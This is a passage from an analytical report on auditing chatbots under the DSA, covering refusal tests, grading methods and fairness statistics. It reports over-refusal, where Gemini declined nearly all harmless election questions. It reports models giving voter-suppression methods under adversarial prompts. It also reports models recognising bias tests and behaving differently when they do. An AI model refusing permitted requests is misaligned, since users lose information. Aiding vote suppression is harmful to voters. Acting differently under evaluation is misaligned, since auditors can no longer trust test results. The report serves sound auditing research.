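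Twenty of the prompts for each election were matched, differing only in details such as "EU" or "US". Copilot refused similar shares overall, 55% of the European versions and 53% of the American ones, because opposite differences in individual languages largely cancelled out. In Italian it refused 95% of the European versions and half of the American ones, while in Dutch it refused 25% and 45%.

The choice of prompts also seems to have mattered. In the test with different election names, Copilot refused 80% of prompts that used the term "EU". The main test's results imply an average refusal rate of about 50% for the same five languages. The smaller test used ten European prompts, which may explain much of the difference.

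A tester must name the interface, as the API results show. In April, Gemini's website refused all ten requests for campaign advice, but in July the Gemini models refused none of them through the API. Five of the eleven models gave methods for discouraging Dutch voters, and one Gemini model suggested false claims about registration deadlines.

Romano and colleagues treat a high refusal rate as a sign that a safeguard works. That makes sense for a request to suppress votes, but many of their 100 prompts were harmless questions, such as how often European elections take place. Gemini's 98% refusal rate means it also left almost every ordinary question unanswered. An auditor could call this a success or a failure, depending on whether they worry more about misinformation or access to information. Answering also carried risks. ChatGPT wrongly answered that no member state makes voting in European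 elections compulsory, when five do.

The comparisons have two other limits. Romano and colleagues contrast Gemini's 98% with Copilot's 50% on "the same English prompts", but the 50% covers all ten languages, and Copilot refused at least 90% of the English prompts. They also sent the July prompts from Dutch IP addresses, so the Polish figure may not match what a voter in Poland would have seen.

### Later tests

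In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) retested Copilot three months later with 50 European prompts in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. They found by chance that refusals had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, leaving the rate across the four languages at roughly 30%. An auditor who measured only consistency between languages would have reported an improvement, even though most of the protection had disappeared.

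Nobody appears to have repeated the full ten-language test in 2025 or 2026. Refusals have also become a less useful measure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude have started answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Newer tests therefore mostly measure answer quality.

One of these tests took place in the EU, before the Hungarian election of April 2026. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of political beliefs that each matched one party's positions, then asked for voting advice, so it knew which party a reliable system should name. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concludes that neither system gave reliable guidance. In July, the group called for general-purpose AI systems to come under the DSA's rules for very large search engines, according to MLex's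 *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026).

A study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, one of several American tests that appeared before the midterms, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

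The year's results do not establish a trend, because the tests used different prompts, chatbots and grading rules. Forum AI's figure from May was 36%, Nix reports that "nearly a third" of answers were incomplete or outdated in September, and the October figure was 13.9%. To show that a chatbot has improved, a tester would have to repeat a test on it with the same prompts and grading rules.

### Where the prompts come from

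Testers can invent prompts, collect them from real use, or design them to make the system fail.

Prompts that researchers write themselves are useful for comparisons. Romano and colleagues wrote their own questions, so they could ask the same ones in ten languages. They showed that Copilot treated German and English differently, but not how often this affected German users, because nobody knew how often people asked those questions.

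Prompts from real use can show how often people get a bad answer, if the tester draws them at random from everything people ask. Outsiders can rarely do this. Çetin and colleagues mention a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that practical guidance and information seeking were the two largest categories. This gives a tester a rough idea of what people want, but it doesn't supply the questions they ask about a specific topic, such as elections in Latvia. The provider has the conversations, so it or its auditor could draw a random sample.

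Even then, a simple random sample can miss small groups. In the earlier example, one election question in a hundred is in Latvian, and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten in Latvian, and the chatbot would get perhaps two of them wrong. As a remedy, Sekwenz and colleagues discuss stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the material into groups and samples each one separately. With 500 Latvian questions and 500 others, the tester would see the Latvian problem clearly. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester would weight the Latvian results at 1%.

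Adversarial prompts, such as the request for a plan to keep Dutch people from voting, show what a determined person can get out of a system. One successful attack is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. But the failure rate on such prompts mostly reflects how skilled and persistent the attackers were, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard fails for ordinary users.

Audit reports should give results for ordinary and adversarial prompts separately. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) used 15 ordinary and 5 adversarial prompts for each US state it covered. If a chatbot failed 3% of the ordinary prompts and 40% of the adversarial ones, the combined failure rate would be about 12%. That number would describe neither normal use nor deliberate misuse, and the tester could change it by adding more prompts of one kind.

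### Simulated users

The simulated users that Solarova and colleagues propose could reveal faults that develop over weeks of use, which single prompts from a fresh account can't. The tester begins with an audit question and writes scenarios that set out each imaginary user's profile, history and actions. Automated accounts, or people playing the roles, then use the live service while the tester records what it shows them. The tester then compares the groups using a measure chosen in advance.

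In their example, a tester checks whether a social network shows minors fewer personalised advertisements than adults. One group of accounts has ages from 14 to 17, and the other has ages from 18 to 25. The tester spreads both groups evenly across genders, EU countries and interests such as beauty, gaming and fitness. Each account searches for and watches videos on its assigned interest, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days. The tester counts the advertisements that match each account's assigned interest.

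Their interpretation of the result is weak. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors if minors did not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, but the same result could occur if the platform personalised advertisements for neither group, or if the test was too small to detect a difference. It would be safer to compare minors with each other. The test could show the same neutral videos to two groups of 15-year-olds, one with a history of fitness videos and the other with a history of gaming videos. If the fitness group sees more fitness advertisements, its history has probably influenced the advertising.

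This design could also work for the advertisements in ChatGPT, with conversations instead of videos. For three weeks, the tester would use half of the accounts in each age group to ask about fitness and the other half to ask about gaming. The tester would then ask the same neutral questions from every account and count the fitness advertisements that appeared.

The result would have a different legal meaning, however, because the DSA's ban on profiling minors for advertising applies to online platforms, not to search engines. Unless part of ChatGPT counts as an online platform, evidence of such profiling would mainly be relevant to the risks to minors that OpenAI has to assess under Article 34.

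Testers could also use the same accounts to test the answers. They could ask the same question about extreme dieting from every account on the first day and again after three weeks of conversation. If the answers became more dangerous only in the accounts with a long history of talking about weight loss, the testers would have found a fault that single prompts would not reveal.

Auditors can also use simulated users to check whether a service describes itself accurately. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations with "You commented on similar videos" to accounts that had never commented on anything. With a chatbot, a tester could delete a stored memory and check whether later answers still draw on it.

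The method has practical limits, many of which Solarova and colleagues acknowledge. The software is hard to build for each service, scripted users behave less naturally than real ones, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing such audits. Age is particularly difficult to simulate if a provider estimates it from behaviour, because a simulated 15-year-old who writes like an adult researcher may get the adult version of the service.

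### Grading by people and by language models

A program can detect Copilot's fixed refusal sentence, but judging whether an answer is misleading or dangerous requires more than matching text. Human graders need a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives examples. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people grade every item independently and that a panel of experts settle their disagreements.

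The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that both people graded the same way, but this can be misleading when bad answers are rare. Two graders who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without much thought. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people grade 100 answers and each marks ten as dangerous, but only five answers appear in both sets of ten. They agree on 90 answers, five that both marked as dangerous and 85 that neither did. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the 90% agreement here is fairly modest. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can also handle more than two graders, missing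 grades and ordered scales.

A low agreement score between graders often means that the codebook is vague. A high score shows that they apply it in the same way, but they could still share a mistaken idea of what the law requires.

Few projects can pay two people to read 107,021 answers, so a tester may want a language model to do the grading. But even an accurate grader can badly distort a small error rate. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 80 dangerous answers and 198 harmless ones. The tester would then report that 2.8% of answers are dangerous when the true rate is 1%, even though the model graded almost 98% of the answers correctly.

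The tester can correct the total if human experts have measured both kinds of mistake on a random sample. The sample has to include answers the model passed as harmless, because checking only the flagged answers would not find the 20 dangerous ones it missed.

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Can't LLMs do that?*, report on a workshop about this kind of grading at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). In February 2025, twelve participants from law, social science and computer science tried out language models for classifying online content in DSA audits. Much of their advice was practical:

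- Use open models, so that others can reproduce the grades, and set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero.
- Give the model only a few categories at a time, because shorter instructions worked better than a whole codebook.
- Include legal definitions, but avoid rare or very technical terms, which can confuse the model.
- Ask for an explanation of each grade, and test the instructions repeatedly in different wording.
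- Have a person check the rare categories.

The participants disagreed about two common techniques. Examples in the instructions can help, but the model may stick to them too closely. An option to answer "not applicable" can prevent forced guesses, but a model may choose it whenever it is slightly unsure.

The workshop did not produce accuracy figures, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether a model's grades are good enough to support a conclusion. Some of the advice improves consistency more than accuracy. For example, a model that grades an output wrongly will tend to repeat the mistake at a temperature of zero. Sekwenz and colleagues see language models as a way to examine more material under human supervision, not as a replacement for expert graders.

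### What output tests can establish

Output tests work best when the answer itself contains the evidence. For example, AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's search feature linked to Russian state media banned in the EU. Anyone can verify this by comparing the links with the list of banned outlets.

Causes are much harder to establish. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US election, in which the models described Joe Biden less favourably after Kamala Harris replaced him as the candidate. The researchers cautioned that his withdrawal may not have been the cause, because other things had changed too.

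| Property | Can an output test establish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes | A refusal is usually easy to recognise, though a tester must still decide whether it was appropriate |
| Sourcing | Yes | Anyone can open the links and check whether they support the answer |
| Consistency across languages | Yes | The tester can ask the same question in each language and compare the answers, if the translations are good |
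| Disclosure notices, such as a warning about errors | Yes | The notice either appears or doesn't |
| Frequency in real use | Poorly | Outsiders don't know what people ask or how often |
| Causes | Poorly | Training, instructions, filters and web sources can all produce the same fault |
| Effects on people | Poorly | A wrong deadline in an answer doesn't show that anybody believed it or missed the vote |

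## Fairness: definitions and a worked test

Output tests can also measure whether a chatbot treats two groups of people differently. The tester first has to decide what equal treatment means, since the same answers can be fair under one common definition and unfair under another, and the DSA doesn't specify which to use.

### Where fairness enters the DSA

The DSA's rules on systemic risk address fairness through the right to non-discrimination. Under Article 34(1)(b), the risk assessment must cover this right, among other rights, as set out in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The list is open, so other traits may count.

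The DSA doesn't ban every disparity, and some differences between groups are harmless or even necessary.

Another route is Article 14(4), which requires intermediary services of any size to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce the restrictions in their terms and conditions, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. If a chatbot's provider suspended users with Arabic names more readily than others for the same conduct, Article 14(4) would clearly be relevant. It is less clear whether the article covers a chatbot's refusal to answer. It concerns restrictions on information that users provide, which includes prompts, but the drafters were mainly thinking of posts and accounts.

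EU equality law also distinguishes two forms of discrimination, which gives an auditor a legal reason to use more than one measure. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A tester would look for it by changing the trait and keeping everything else the same. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. A tester would look for this by comparing how the groups fare in practice.

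None of these provisions sets a fairness metric or a maximum gap, and the AI Act is no more precise. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that its rules on training data for high-risk systems treat a bias as relevant if it is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sensibly propose that whoever turns such wording into a number should declare the number openly, justify it and store it with the test result.

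### What a provider may be claiming

A provider that writes "our chatbot treats everyone fairly" could mean that it has a fairness policy, that it ran a fairness process, or that outcomes are equal, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our rules forbid discriminatory answers" | The policy, its date, and the instructions based on it | Whether the chatbot follows the rules |
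| "We test every new model for bias" | Dated test plans, prompts and results, and records of what staff did about bad results | Whether the tests were any good and the results acceptable |
| "Women and men get equally accurate answers" | An output test of the live product, with a stated definition, tolerance and margin of error | Groups, languages and tasks outside the test |

So far, DSA auditors have mostly gathered evidence about policies and processes, which can't support a claim of equal outcomes.

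### Three definitions of equal treatment

Refusals are a convenient example, because a chatbot either refuses a prompt or answers it. Suppose the prompts come from two groups of users, A and B.

Equal outcome rates require the chatbot to refuse both groups equally often. Researchers call this "demographic parity", and Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, use it as their standard measure. For refusals, it becomes:

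outcome gap = P(refusal | A) − P(refusal | B)

Here P(refusal | A) is the probability that the chatbot refuses a prompt from group A. Measured gaps are almost never exactly zero, so the person who commissions the audit sets a tolerance, and the chatbot passes if the gap is below the tolerance.

Equal error rates require the chatbot to make mistakes equally often for both groups. It can make two kinds, refusing a harmless prompt or answering a harmful one:

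P(refusal | A, harmless) = P(refusal | B, harmless)

P(answer | A, harmful) = P(answer | B, harmful)

Meeting both conditions is called "equalized odds". A weaker standard, "equality of opportunity", requires only the first, which protects people with a legitimate request. Under either standard, someone has to decide which prompts are harmful before the test begins.

The third definition, equal treatment of matched prompts, compares versions of the same prompt. The tester takes a prompt x, writes one version with detail a and another with detail b, such as two names, and averages the difference over all prompts:

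average effect = average over x of [P(refusal | x with a) − P(refusal | x with b)]

An average difference of zero can hide opposite effects, as it did when Copilot refused more of the European election prompts in Italian and more of the American ones in Dutch. A stricter version of the definition requires the difference to be close to zero for every prompt.

Most chatbot answers are free text, so there is no yes or no to count. Paul and Nandy note that bias can instead appear in an answer's tone, caution or level of detail. They measure eight such features and test whether these change when only the demographic detail in a request changes.

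The result of a fairness test can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports on a hiring system that appeared unbiased on measures of who made the shortlist, but changing the details that signalled identity moved candidates several places within the list on average. A chatbot that recommends five lawyers could have the same fault, and a tester who checked only which names appeared would miss it.

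### How the definitions conflict

In a hypothetical test, a chatbot receives 1,000 prompts from each of two groups, A and B. Group A's prompts include 100 harmful ones, and group B's include 200. The chatbot refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, whichever group sends them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 18 of 900 | 16 of 800 |
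| All prompts refused | 10.8% | 19.6% |

The error rates are equal, and if the chatbot ignores who is asking, it also treats matched prompts equally. But the outcome rates differ by 8.8 points. To lower group B's rate to group A's 10.8% without changing how it treats harmless prompts, the chatbot would have to answer 108 of B's 200 harmful prompts, compared with 10 of A's 100. It could instead refuse more of A's harmless prompts, but that would be unfair in another way.

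The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let h be the share of a group's prompts that are harmful, t the refusal rate for harmful prompts and f the rate for harmless ones. If t and f are the same for both groups, then:

outcome gap = (h for A − h for B) × (t − f)

In the example, the gap is (0.10 − 0.20) × (0.90 − 0.02), or −8.8 percentage points. It disappears only if both groups send the same share of harmful prompts, or if the chatbot's filter is useless because it refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often.

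Biswas and colleagues used a language model to label online comments as toxic or not, and the outcome rates for comments about Christians and comments about Muslims differed by 22.8 points. The model could be biased, or one set of comments could have contained more abuse, and the outcome gap alone can't show which.

Equal treatment of matched prompts can also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose a crude filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "breast". Changing the user's name from Anna to Peter doesn't change the result, so the chatbot passes the matched-prompt test. But in real use, the filter would block harmless questions about breast cancer and breastfeeding, most of them from women. Matched prompts are good at finding direct discrimination, but they can miss indirect discrimination because they remove the differences in what people ask.

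### Health advice that should differ by sex

Equal treatment is sometimes the wrong goal. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia in a man when his haemoglobin is below 130 grams per litre, but in a woman who isn't pregnant only when it is below 120. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 such women each tell a chatbot that their result is 125 and ask whether they are anaemic. A chatbot that uses both thresholds would say yes to the men and no to the women. If it used 130 for everybody, it would treat both groups equally but wrongly tell the women that they are anaemic.

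| Definition | Chatbot with both thresholds | Chatbot with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome rates | Fails: says yes to all the men and none of the women | Passes: says yes to everybody |
| Equal treatment of matched prompts | Fails: changing the sex changes the answer | Passes |
| Equal error rates | Passes: makes no errors | Fails: is wrong for every woman |

Requiring equal error rates gives a sensible result here, but it isn't sufficient either. A chatbot that gave the wrong answer to half of the men and half of the women would pass, so an auditor also needs to limit the error rate itself. The two mistakes also have different consequences. A woman who is wrongly told she is anaemic may take iron tablets she doesn't need, while a man who is wrongly told he is fine may miss an early sign of disease.

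Doctors can sort the questions before the test by whether the answer should depend on the person's sex. For a sprained ankle, sex should make no difference, so matched prompts work well. For haemoglobin, the tester should compare each answer with the correct one for that person.

Many existing fairness tests don't make this distinction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them for language models and found that 32 rested on the idea that a model should ignore group membership. They therefore wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups and half of which require it not to. One measure, "difference awareness", is the share of questions in the first half for which the model correctly picks the group that the difference concerns:

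difference awareness = correct answers / all questions where the groups differ

Each question has three options, so guessing would score one third. A companion measure penalises models that draw distinctions where there are no differences. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire because they push a model towards treating everybody the same even when the facts differ.

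*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before making a decision improved results across four sets of questions and ten models. A provider could therefore try this without retraining its model.

### A worked test

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot answers harmless questions about Christians and Muslims equally readily. An auditor collects 2,000 different harmless questions about each group and asks each one once. Every refusal is an error, so the test compares the error rates for the two groups. The numbers are invented.

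| Questions about | Number asked | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2,000 | 120 | 6.0% |
| Muslims | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% |

The gap is 1.5 percentage points. To see how much of it could be due to chance, the auditor calculates the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if somebody repeated the test with new questions:

standard error = √(0.060 × 0.940 / 2,000 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0079, or 0.79 points

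The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 1.6 points. The interval around the gap therefore runs from about −0.05 to 3.05 points, which barely includes zero.

#### Repeated templates

This calculation assumes that the 2,000 questions are independent. Writing that many is hard work, so suppose the auditor instead wrote 200 templates for each group and asked each one ten times. Ten answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. A correlation within templates of 0 would mean that they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 would mean that all ten are the same. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

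design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 2.8, from about 1.6 to 2.6 points, and the interval now runs from −1.1 to 4.1. The 2,000 answers per group contain about as much information as 710 independent ones. Further repetition wouldn't help much, because at this correlation 200 templates can never provide more information than 1,000 independent answers, however often the auditor repeats them.

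If both groups share the same templates, with only the religion changed, the auditor can do better by comparing the two versions of each template directly. This largely cancels out differences in how likely each question is to trigger a refusal. But the number of templates still matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used six medical cases in part of the study. With the case as the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value was 0.031. After correction for seven comparisons, no result from those cases could have been statistically significant, however large the bias.

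#### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove equality

With 2,000 independent questions per group, the provider could truthfully report "no significant difference", because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a gap of 3 percentage points, so the test hasn't ruled out that the chatbot refuses questions about Muslims roughly 50% more often than questions about Christians.

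A provider that wanted to report "no significant difference" could make that result more likely by asking fewer questions. With 200 questions per group and the same refusal rates, the margin would be almost 5 points.

To show equality, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which means setting a tolerance in advance and then showing that the gap is smaller. With a tolerance of 2 points, the whole interval, by convention a 90% interval, has to lie between −2 and 2. Here it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the auditor can't conclude that the rates are equal within the tolerance.

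The number of independent questions needed per group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.02² ≈ 2,800

In this formula, 0.07 is the expected refusal rate and 0.02 is the tolerance. The value 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equality to 5%, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equality if the true gap is zero. The required number rises to about 7,800 with ten repeats per template and the correlation above. A small true gap would also increase it.

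The DSA doesn't say whether 2 points is an acceptable tolerance. That may be acceptable for refusals of general questions about religion, although the gap could still be more than a quarter of the average refusal rate. It would be far too large for answers that encourage self-harm.

#### Rare failures and many groups

Detecting rare failures also requires a large test. Suppose the auditor asks 3,000 independent questions and finds no abusive answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor therefore still can't rule out a rate of about one abusive answer in a thousand.

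Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no true differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Statistical corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but they also make real disparities harder to find. An auditor should therefore name the most important comparisons before seeing any results.

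### Studies of chatbot users

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers ran an early large test of whether ChatGPT treats its users fairly. They used 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and public collections of chats. They generated answers to the same prompts under different user names, which signalled two genders and four racial groups. A language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

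Chance alone produces some stereotypical pairs. If a chatbot suggests teaching to half of all users and engineering to the other half, regardless of name, a quarter of the pairs will have a woman with teaching and a man with engineering. Another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

net stereotype rate = P(pair matches the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

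For gender, this rate was below 0.1% over random prompts. It was higher for some tasks, and it exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, for a story. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the quality of answers, but that alone doesn't prove the quality was equal. Human raters agreed well with the model's judgements about gender but less well about race. The main weakness for an outsider is that the private prompts can't be shared, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

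A user's earlier conversations may reveal more about who they are than their name does. A 2025 study by Kearney and colleagues found that chatbots recommended lower salaries to non-white users based on conversation histories that never mentioned ethnicity. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such gaps. They took two collections with about 34,500 real conversations, added questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics, and recorded how three openly available models answered.

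Many gaps were statistically significant but small. Where the salary gap was significant, recommendations for the two most different groups differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap between such groups ranged from 0.7 points on legal questions to 2.2 points on benefits. By contrast, recommendations for two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000, and the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's background did. A fairness test based on groups would mostly miss this disparity, because two people of the same age, sex and ethnicity can get very different advice if one of them had been asking about travel.

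The way a tester signals a user's group can also change the conclusion of a fairness test. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes were more alike for Black and White users signalled in the same way (a correlation of about 0.98) than for the same group signalled in different ways (about 0.66).

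Tonneau and colleagues found little or no average gap when they used names to signal a user's ethnicity, but often found one when they used explicit labels or dialect. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some of these signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. An auditor who tests only names could therefore clear a chatbot that treats people differently once they state their ethnicity.

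### Studies of people described in prompts

A chatbot can also be unfair to somebody other than its user, such as a patient whose case a doctor types in. In a study summarised in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, kept the medical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

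Young and Matthews got a very different result for pain treatment in November 2026. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex and collected 58,080 answers. Of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient, 25 looked significant on their own, but none remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant under a less strict correction within a single model, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients.

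They also asked each model the same question again with nothing changed. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than repetition alone did, typically by half a percentage point. Any study that counts changed answers needs this baseline, because a model whose answers change in 10% of repeats will also appear to be affected by race in about 10% of cases.

Their evidence of equality is stronger for pain ratings than for decisions to offer an opioid. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, every difference was within one point. For opioid decisions on the clinicians' cases, they could establish equality within 10 percentage points for 229 of 238 comparisons, and covering all of them required a tolerance of about 16. They rightly say that they detected no difference, not that they proved there was none. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity.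 The same White male patient received the high dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

The two medical studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Omar and colleagues also varied income, housing and sexual orientation, asked about different decisions and used older models. A provider that relied on the later result would have shown little about homeless or gay patients.

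In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) found a disparity larger than the tolerance they had set in advance. They asked seven models, six of them small open ones, to choose between five fictional doctors whose names, ratings and fees varied at random. Across 40,068 answers, a female name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.2, entirely above the tolerance of 1.5 points. Black, Hispanic and South Asian names also had advantages of 1.3 to 2.9 points over White names.

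A better patient rating had a much larger effect, of up to 31 points. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave. An auditor who asked the chatbot to explain its recommendations would have found almost no sign of the pattern that emerged from comparing many choices.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. When identical applications appeared side by side, the models ranked them all equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, so the researchers based their ranking results on these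 disguised tests.

None of the study's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. To check that the method could find a disparity, the researchers planted artificial ones in the data. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 positions, about as much as any demographic effect in the study. DSA auditors could plant gaps in the same way to learn what size of disparity their tests would miss.

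Refusals, the subject of the worked test, also vary with the group a prompt mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more willing to write toxic content about dominant groups than about marginalised ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models sometimes refused harmless prompts just because they named a religious or ethnic group. It also showed that raw gaps in refusal rates can be misleading, because some groups appear more often in a test set's toxic prompts. After adjusting for this, it found gaps of up to 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken. These gaps are close to the invented gap of 1.5 points, so a test with 2,000 questions per group could easily fail to show whether they exist.

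Applying these results to ChatGPT in Europe would require new tests. Researchers mostly questioned models directly, without the system prompt, filters and memory of the finished product, and many used American names and racial categories. An EU auditor would need test cases for other groups, such as Roma users or Germans with Turkish names, and would often have to infer who belongs to which group because providers rarely record ethnicity or religion.

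## Inclusion: languages, dialects, disability and viewpoints

A chatbot can pass every fairness test and still serve some people badly. For example, its answers in Maltese may be equally poor for women and men. A blind user who can't find the "send" button gets no answer at all, so comparing users' answers won't reveal the problem. Fairness concerns how a service treats the people who reach it, while inclusion also concerns how well it works for everyone who might need it, and which people and views its answers leave out. The two overlap because language and disability are also grounds of discrimination under the EU Charter.

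The DSA doesn't define inclusion. The word covers at least four things that an auditor can measure separately.

| Sense of inclusion | Basis in EU law | Possible test | What the test can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality across languages and dialects | Article 34(2) DSA, under which the risk assessment must consider regional and linguistic aspects | Ask the same questions in each language or dialect | How large a gap is acceptable |
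| Usability for disabled people | European Accessibility Act; non-discrimination in Article 34(1)(b) DSA | Disabled people try to complete set tasks | How much extra effort is acceptable |
| Representation of groups in generated text and images | Non-discrimination in Article 34(1)(b) DSA | Repeat a neutral prompt many times and count who appears | Whom the results should resemble |
| Range of viewpoints and sources | Media pluralism in Article 34(1)(b) DSA | Count the positions and outlets in answers to disputed questions | Which positions deserve a place |

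None of the DSA provisions requires equal results.

### Languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of chatbot answers in several languages. Twenty-two public broadcasters put 30 news questions from real searches to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Problems with sources were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

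The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. EBU and BBC warn that they didn't design the study to compare languages this way. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others. Each broadcaster also told the chatbots to use its own news where possible, so its results partly depend on its website.

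The EBU's press release (2025) called the problem systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The study shows that problems occurred in every language tested, but not that they were equally common. It also left out 13 of the 24 official EU languages, including Maltese and Latvian. Answers without a single link to a source were rarer in English, a difference that a program can detect without relying on the graders' judgement.

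*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) covered all 24 languages. Nine models played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden terms. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how often a model finished a game within the rules with how well it played. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | German | Latvian | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
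| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 45.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 12.3 |

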